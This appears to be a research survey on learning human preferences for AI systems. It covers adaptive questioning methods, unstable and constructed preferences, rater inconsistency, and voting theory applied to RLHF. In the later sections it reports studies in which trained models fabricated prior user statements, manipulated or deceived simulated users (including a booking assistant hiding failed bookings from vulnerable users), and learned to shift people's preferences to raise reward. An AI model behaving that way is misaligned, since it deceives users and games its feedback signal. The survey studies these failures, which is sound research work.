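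GUIDE stores firm requirements separately as rules. If the traveller mentions her employer's $400 fare cap, the assistant can exclude B from work trips without concluding that her time is worth little. GUIDE also looks for possible cut-offs and asks about them, so she might not have to bring up the cap herself.

In the test, GUIDE recommended one of 75 investment portfolios to each of five invented investors. Each investor had a hidden linear utility function, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions on the investor's behalf. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs, where zero means GUIDE always recommended the best portfolio. The basic version lacked prior knowledge from a survey of real investors and couldn't discover new dimensions.

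| After question | OPEN | Basic GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Most of GUIDE's early advantage came from the survey and the discovery of dimensions. The wider range of questions helped slightly at first but then made results worse, and by question 15 the full system was no better than the basic one. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late questions disturbed estimates that were already good, and note that a deployed system would normally have stopped by then.

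The comparison with OPEN is uneven because OPEN used GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model than GUIDE's Claude Opus 4.7. GUIDE's advantage was smaller over language models that conducted their own interviews. It reached its lowest regret sooner than those models for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three. The test may still have favoured GUIDE, because the investors' utilities were linear, as GUIDE assumes.

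### Using what other people answered

A system can ask fewer questions if it has learned which preferences tend to go together. Bose and colleagues studied how people want a problem explained, for example formally, with humour or with worked examples. Each problem came with 15 possible preferences, but the average user cared about only two to four of them. Their method, CAPE, learns correlations between preferences from other users' complete profiles. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE infers that they probably want formal definitions and asks about those next. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to match that profile.

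On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, averaged 68.5. On the mathematics problems, it had learned to ask everybody the same questions.

A third method asked no questions and assumed that everyone had average preferences. It scored between 72 and 82 on the four kinds of problem, averaging 75.5. Asking five well-chosen questions therefore added about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved roughly one question. Most of the benefit came from knowing the population, which helps typical users more than someone like Park and colleagues' minority traveller.

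*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to values. It trains a network to summarise a person's survey answers as 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain those numbers are. A second network uses these numbers to slightly adjust the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, so that it answers more as that person would. The uncertainty estimate determines which survey question to ask next and when to stop.

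On World Values Survey data from Britain and the United States, VISTA stopped after about 8 of 131 questions on average. It achieved 94 percent of the accuracy gain that a person's full record would have provided, while a standard adaptive test achieved at most 42 percent. The two differed by only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that the full record would have raised accuracy by about three points. On a second survey, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions and achieved 63 percent of the gain, about the same as the standard test.

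### Real people and simulated ones

Only two of the six main studies questioned anybody live.

| Study | Whose preferences | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people | The people themselves |
| OPEN | About 40 people per method | The people themselves |
| CAPE | Simulated users | A language model |
| *When to Ask a Question* | 5,000 people who ranked sushi | Existing records |
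| VISTA | Survey respondents, plus simulated users in one test | Existing records or a formula |
| GUIDE | Five invented investors | A language model |

Simulation takes few resources and gives researchers a known right answer, which they need to calculate regret. It can show whether a method recovers preferences that fit its assumptions, but not how long real people will keep answering, how often they will misread a question, or whether they will be happy with the result. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences may also be noisy, inconsistent or changing.

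A trained questioner can also exploit a simulated user. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more cooperative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated users accepted these claims, though a real customer would probably have objected.

How well simulation works depends on the topic. Li and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4 simulating people with various backgrounds and beliefs. The methods that did well with the simulated people generally did well with the real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. Recorded answers avoid this problem because they come from real people, but those people didn't answer the questions in the order the system chose. Survey answers can also differ from what people do.

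*PRISM-X* (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in an earlier study and asked them to compare models, including some personalised to those ratings, without telling them which was which.

### Free conversation or an explicit utility function?

Evidence from real answers suggests that predictions are more accurate when an explicit model weighs a person's preferences. Besides OPEN's result, VISTA's summary network predicted 79 percent of held-out survey answers when it had a person's full record. Llama predicted 62 percent with the same record in its prompt, and 65 percent when VISTA adjusted it. Language models also failed to beat a linear utility in the heart transplant study. However, OPEN's comparison used GPT-4 and VISTA's used a small model from 2024, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 came much closer in GUIDE's tests. The explicit models' advantage may shrink as language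 models improve.

Free conversation is better than comparisons at identifying what belongs in the utility function. For example, a traveller could mention a fear of small aircraft in reply to an open question, but comparisons of price and time would not reveal it. People may also want different questions at different points in a conversation. In a preliminary user study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that neither questions about attributes nor questions about particular items worked best throughout. A sensible approach is to start with open questions and switch to comparisons once the main considerations are clear.

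Neither open-ended questions nor comparisons between options clearly take less effort to answer. OPEN's participants reported similar mental demand for both. But they were paid to spend five minutes answering, so their ratings don't show how many questions a customer would tolerate before booking elsewhere. In the heart transplant survey, nearly half the people who started gave up.

An explicit utility function is easier to inspect than a transcript. The assistant could show the traveller that it values her time at $69 an hour and excludes work flights above $400. If she changed either number, the assistant could calculate exactly which bookings would change. She could also read a GATE transcript and add a correction, but neither she nor a developer could tell from the text how much weight the model would give it. VISTA's 32 numbers are harder to read than the utility function or the transcript,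 although their main effect on the World Values Survey answers tracked religious traditionalism.

A person who can read a number may still be unable to correct it. When Handa and colleagues showed people the features behind each comparison instead of a question in ordinary language, OPEN became significantly worse at predicting their choices. People's own rankings of the features also poorly predicted which articles they chose. A traveller might therefore change an accurate estimate of v to a wrong one.

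GUIDE's editing tools are for developers, who can review each rule learned from the investor survey as an English sentence and change or delete it before it affects anyone. The traveller would find it easier to check a specific choice than an hourly value for her time. At $69 an hour, the assistant would book C over B, so it could tell her that C arrives an hour later but saves $90, and ask whether she agrees.

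## Do people have stable preferences to learn?

The traveller may find it hard to check a figure of $69 an hour because she never had a figure in mind. The methods described so far treat her answers as noisy evidence of a utility function that existed before anyone asked. Psychologists and political scientists have tested that assumption for sixty years by asking people the same thing twice. The answers often differ, sometimes in ways that noise can't explain.

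### One pair of bets, two rankings

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

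If one utility function determined both answers, people would also put the higher price on the bet they chose. The table shows the results for six pairs of bets.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

In nearly half of the choices, students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In almost all of these cases, they chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet.

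Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this table. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. Then the share of consistent answers minus the share of contradictory ones is

(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s) = (0.085 + 0.459) − (0.425 + 0.031) = 0.088

and the product of the two consistent shares minus the product of the two contradictory ones is

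p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s) = 0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031 = 0.026

Dividing the second line by the first gives p(1 − p) ≈ 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no true preference combined with random slips fits the data.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. In a version with real money, 11 of 14 students still made such reversals, choosing the safe bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and his prices were each consistent, but they ranked the bets in opposite orders. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference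 in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect in Las Vegas.

A flight assistant could run into this too. It might get one value of v by asking the traveller how much she would pay to save four hours, and another by asking her to choose between A and B. Repeating either question would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two estimates closer together.

### Lives saved and lives lost

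The wording of a question can matter as much as its format. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same outcomes, but read that 400 people would die under the certain option, and only 22 percent chose it.

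A utility function takes outcomes as its input, so it gives the same value to 200 saved out of 600 and 400 dead. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that they avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

Another of their problems shows that such effects can vanish when people see the combined outcomes of their choices. On one page, students chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way, yet only 3 percent of students made them. When Tversky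 and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 picked the better one.

### Answers without opinions

Some survey answers may not reflect any preference. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions every two years. Only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart, but they agreed about equally well. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions on an issue and the rest answered more or less at random.

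Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how vague the survey questions were and found that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in citizens' answers when they were asked again. In his view, the citizens did have opinions, but the survey measured them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that asking people only twice isn't enough to distinguish a real change of mind from random fluctuation. Most RLHF data sets provide even less evidence, because raters usually see each pair of answers only once.

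An unstable answer can therefore mean three things. The person may have a preference but sometimes answer wrongly, in which case more answers will average out the errors. She may construct a preference when asked, so her answer reflects real concerns, but the question's wording and format determine which ones she weighs most. More answers to the same question then measure more precisely what she prefers under that one framing. Or she may have no preference, in which case more answers won't reveal one. A standard Bradley–Terry fit treats all three cases as noise.

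Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, conclude that a system that only has to predict a choice should ask its questions under conditions like those of the real choice, including whatever would bias it. They say a system that advises someone should instead help her form a considered view, for instance by making her face trade-offs she would rather avoid. They borrow earlier researchers' comparison of elicitation to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that it builds preferences instead of uncovering them.

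This counts against asking as few questions as possible. A system that asks five questions and fills in the rest from other users' answers may predict the traveller's choices well. But she won't have thought through the trade-offs, so she may not understand or accept its advice.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. They examined PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

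By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. For the median rater, the rates were 56 percent in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a wider count in the paper's appendix, which used the same similarity threshold, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

These rates overstate the problem. The researchers matched PRISM pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical answers. Raters should give different scores to a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other.

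The other three pairs are better evidence because they make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 percent of the differences exceeded 30 points.

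In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each pair by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgement conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
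| No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The table can't show how common each type is among raters' answers in general, because the researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent. They acknowledge this, and also that other people might classify borderline cases differently. The method explains part of the pattern, because they counted a case as "no preference" largely when they could not imagine a preference about its content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were put in that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, although the researchers are mainly worried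 about value judgements.

### When removing raters changes the label

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency in a different way, by sorting the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random set of prompts scored by the same rater. The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of prompts.

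Because RLHF projects often have only a few raters per item, the researchers simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and taking a majority vote. In the appendix, they report that 17 prompts switched when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Close votes can flip whenever the panel changes, so a comparison with removing raters at random would make the result easier to interpret.

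The measure is also open to question. It uses no repeated or reworded prompts, and a rater who separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same high score, even though the first rater may be the better judge. The result shows that the choice of raters can change what a model learns to treat as harmful, but it doesn't show that the removed raters lacked preferences.

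Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several other interpretations of the inconsistencies. Raters may have been inattentive, though the researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. A richer noise model, with separate settings for each rater and item, might account for much of the variation. The inconsistencies may also have a negligible effect on finished models. The researchers leave open how common the problem is and whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

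### Ten rounds of the same kidney question

Deliberately repeating a question gives cleaner evidence. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

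In the larger study, people made their usual choice more than 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three pairs where people disagreed more. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer when a pair was repeated.

The instability doesn't seem to come from haste. On the contested pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the others. Answers were least stable where a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

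The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 83 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 78 percent. The difference is small partly because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. Even models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. Much of the apparent change within a person is therefore fitting error.

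Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person tended to agree less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

People changed in different ways that the averages don't show. Those with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. The least steady group kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one. When a Bradley–Terry network was trained on some of one person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. In three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also increased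 with the number of questions since training.

An assistant should follow some of these changes and ignore others. Someone who starts basing her choices on fewer features may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which is true, and that systems need to ask people for their reasons.

Asking people what they prefer can change their answer. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their view of it. For two of them, the feature was whether a patient has dependants.

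These studies followed people for two weeks at most, and the participants were members of the public judging invented patients. Doctors making real decisions might have more stable preferences, and anyone's views might shift more over several years.

### Teaching people to fit the model

If people's answers depend on how a system asks, its designers can choose a method that produces answers consistent with their algorithm's assumptions. Lambert notes that the visual layout of options influences people's preferences, and that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although the algorithm treats the labels as independent.

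In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced how people state their preferences. People may judge a clip of behaviour by its total reward or by its regret, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one can learn the wrong reward. The researchers tried showing people the quantity that the assumed model uses, training them to judge by it, and rewording the question. All three interventions brought people's answers significantly closer to the assumed model.

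The researchers aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in a game where the researchers set the rewards, but much less clear for a rater who has no settled view on whether a neutral reply about Kanye West is balanced or evasive. Training her to apply a rule would make her answers consistent, but they would then reflect the rule. That may be exactly what a developer wants, but it would be inaccurate to call the result her preference.

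### Changing the person to earn the reward

A system can also influence people without any designer intending it. Suppose the assistant's reward is the utility of the flight the traveller takes, measured by the preferences she has when she takes it. With v at $60, the best available option is flight C, with a utility of −750. If the assistant persuades her that her time is worth only $20 an hour, flight A has a utility of −480. The reward rises by 270, although by her original preferences A is $90 worse than C. A training algorithm will compare the utilities before and after such a change even though they have no common scale.

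In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to cover preferences that change. In their version, the person's reward function is part of the state, so the system's actions can change it. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing the person in ways the person would not want.

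Choosing which preferences count does not fully solve the problem. Judging the assistant by the traveller's original preferences would stop it from talking her out of valuing her time, but would also ignore what she learns from her first night flight. Judging it by her later preferences would again reward it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Training a system to consider only short-term results helps somewhat, because the system then gains nothing from changing what the person will want later.

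In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related danger by training language models with reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when doing so earned approval. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to mislead users about failed bookings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

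Real people may be harder or easier to fool than these simulated ones. But the incentive exists whenever a system is rewarded for a person's approval and can affect that approval in ways other than serving the person well. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a mild example of this incentive's effects.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their values, reasons and circumstances, and a ranking of options discards most of that information. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale, in which case a complete ranking would misrepresent them. The paper proposes aligning AI systems with norms suited to each system's social role, and having the people affected negotiate those norms.

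For the flight assistant, such norms might include showing the full price, respecting the employer's fare cap, and never steering the traveller towards a flight to earn a commission. These norms would apply just as strongly if the assistant found a way to make her click "thumbs up" more often. They would also rule out persuading her that her time is worth less, and nobody would have to decide which of her preferences count.

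But people have to agree on the norms, and their agreement can be as unstable as their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. They suggest, without testing it, that support for "AI should be honest" might differ from support for "AI should not deceive users". Norms also leave many decisions open. An honest, loyal assistant still has to book A or B, and for that it needs some estimate of v. Similarly, professional duties limit how a human travel agent may serve a client, but the client's wishes decide most of the rest.

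### Where a noisy utility model still works

The evidence against stable preferences is strongest where options are close, unfamiliar or hard to compare. Where one option is clearly better, people choose very consistently, as they did with the easy kidney pairs and with the gambles that Tversky and Kahneman had already combined for them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons have a clearly better option, such as a correct answer paired with a wrong one.

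They also accept that a rater who prefers one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. It also does little harm when raters waver randomly between options they value almost equally, as we saw with wrong answers to the $45 question.

This defence doesn't cover the reversals and framing effects, because those errors are consistently in one direction. If the assistant estimates v at $30 from pricing questions and $60 from choices, it will book different flights depending on which method it used, and adjusting β can't correct the difference.

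Developers can check for such gaps at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a set of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would reveal raters whose answers are close to random. To find constructed preferences, developers would also have to reword some questions, which depends more on skill than on budget.

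## Whose preferences are learned when people disagree?

Most of the flight examples have concerned one traveller. An airline that trains a single booking assistant for all its customers has to pool their answers, and the customers may want different things. Suppose 60 percent of customers value an hour at $40 and 40 percent value it at $100. Compared with flight A, flight B is worth $20 less to each person in the larger group and $220 more to each in the smaller one. Flight A would win a vote by 60 to 40, but flight B has the higher average utility, by $76 per person. That average assumes a dollar is equally important to everyone, which is doubtful, since people who put a low price on their time may simply have less money.

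RLHF doesn't follow either rule. The table shows how often each group picks B and what a single Bradley–Terry model with known β infers from the pooled answers.

| | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers with v = 40 pick B | 40% | 12% |
| Travellers with v = 100 pick B | 99% | 100% |
| All travellers pick B | 64% | 47% |
| Value of v that fits the pooled answers | $52.00 | $44.70 |

The fitted model ranks B first when answers are noisy and A first when they are careful, although nobody's preferences have changed. The ranking switches at a β of about 0.08. When answers are noisy, people with $20 at stake choose almost at random, while people with $220 at stake nearly always pick B, so the pooled figure reflects how much each group cares. When answers are careful, people pick their own favourite whatever the stakes, so the result approaches a majority vote.

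No customer has a v of $52. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the user described by such a model "mythical". Reinforcement learning then exaggerates that user's tastes. If λ is 0.1 and the reference model recommends both flights equally often, the assistant recommends B more than 99 percent of the time in the noisy case and A 76 percent of the time in the careful case.

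### Preference learning as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between raters as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

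The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering the option's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so options with higher scores win more often. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a separate score for each option.

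Suppose there is also a flight C ($390, 6 hours), and people now answer without error. The larger group ranks the flights C, A, B, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A.

| Flight | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |
| C | 100% | 60% | – | 80% |

C ranks first, which is reasonable because it also has the highest average utility. But B now ranks above A, even though 60 percent of travellers still prefer A to B. A would have ranked first if only A and B had been on offer. If C sells out, an assistant that relies on these scores will book B.

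The result also depends on how many versions of each option there are. If we add three tickets almost identical to B, and people choose among those four at random, A's count rises to 48 percent and B's to 46 percent, so A is ahead again. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to an answer when many others are similar to it. This works only if the developer can measure well how similar two answers are.

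A Borda ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. The flight example doesn't meet this condition, because travellers disagree more about a nine-hour flight than a five-hour one. In a higher-stakes example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

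More data can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone. They add that raters can gain by lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the travellers who want B falsely ranked C last, C's count would drop from 80 to 60 percent. C would still win here, but the same tactic could change the winner of a closer contest.

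### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. This is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each answer. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Unlike the uncertainty estimates discussed earlier, this spread represents disagreement in the data, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow.

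They tested both versions on Anthropic's early comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The data given to the reward model didn't indicate which instructions applied to each comparison. They measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The table gives results for the second version.

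| Training data and score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1 percent of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of their score distribution roughly halved the standard model's error rate but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The method also detected that the data were mixed, because the text of the answers explained less of the variation in scores on the combined data (41 percent) than on the separate sets (63 and 53 percent).

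The researchers evaluated reward models but did not train a chatbot with them. The disagreement they studied came from two sets of instructions, and the cautious score suits that case because a refusal is usually the safe choice. Where people disagree about politics or religion, the same score would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, which is itself a value judgement.

### Arrow's theorem and the unanimity test

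Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, shows that every voting rule has some such defect. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
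- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as adding flight C showed. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so a rule that also uses reliable information about how much people care can avoid its impossibility result.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that reward models can fail even the first condition. A Borda count always respects unanimity, but it scores each answer separately, while real reward models calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the case where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each person's ranking also comes from such a sum. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide class of similar methods will sometimes rank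 answer 2 above answer 1 when everyone prefers answer 1. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous pair wrong. The same methods can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce it.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both failures. It adapts Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, by also requiring the ranking to respect unanimity. Their analysis assumes that each person ranks all the candidate answers, which no rater does in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that works with partial rankings. On artificial and real data, the algorithm broke the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did. These proofs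 show that failures can happen, but not how often they happen in a large reward model.

### How much average utility can RLHF lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had. The researchers assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model with the same β, that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that the number of people is unlimited. Because β here applies to utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, it differs from the β per dollar in the flight example.

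If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ)

For a β of 5, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small minority that loves one option and a large majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50-50, so it is impossible to tell from the data which option the minority loves, even though that option has the highest average utility. The logistic curve flattens at the top, so a very strong preference moves the pooled percentages only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

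The table gives the distortion when β is large.

| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept close to a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy, and it does so without a reward model. Even if each person's preferences are consistent, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. No single set of scores can represent all three preferences, but Nash learning handles the cycle by choosing randomly among the three options.

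The exponential result for RLHF requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model tends to write. Developers usually collect comparisons of their own model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. A good worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in every case. With careful travellers and only flights A and B, Nash learning always selects A, as a majority vote would, and gives up the $76.

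An even split on one question might come from people who don't care or from two opposed camps, and asking each person more questions would help tell these apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise average utility or give extra weight to the worst-off. This requires recording which answers came from the same person, which many early RLHF data sets did not do.

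### Who the raters are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to find out how much the choice of raters matters. The sample included about 300 people each in Britain and the United States, chosen to match the census. Participants described their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on topics they chose freely and some about their values or a controversial subject. In the first round of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The data set contains 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile.

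People largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values, rating this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. The ranking of the models also depended on who took part. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of these shifts are noise, since rankings based on random groups of 100 people also varied widely.

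Kirk and colleagues then used the average ratings of random groups to choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups tended to choose worse models. A group of 100 American men chose worse for the American sample as a whole than 100 representative Americans did. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the average American than a representative group did, but worse for non-white Americans. An average can hide a loss to a minority, as it did with the Pell Grant.

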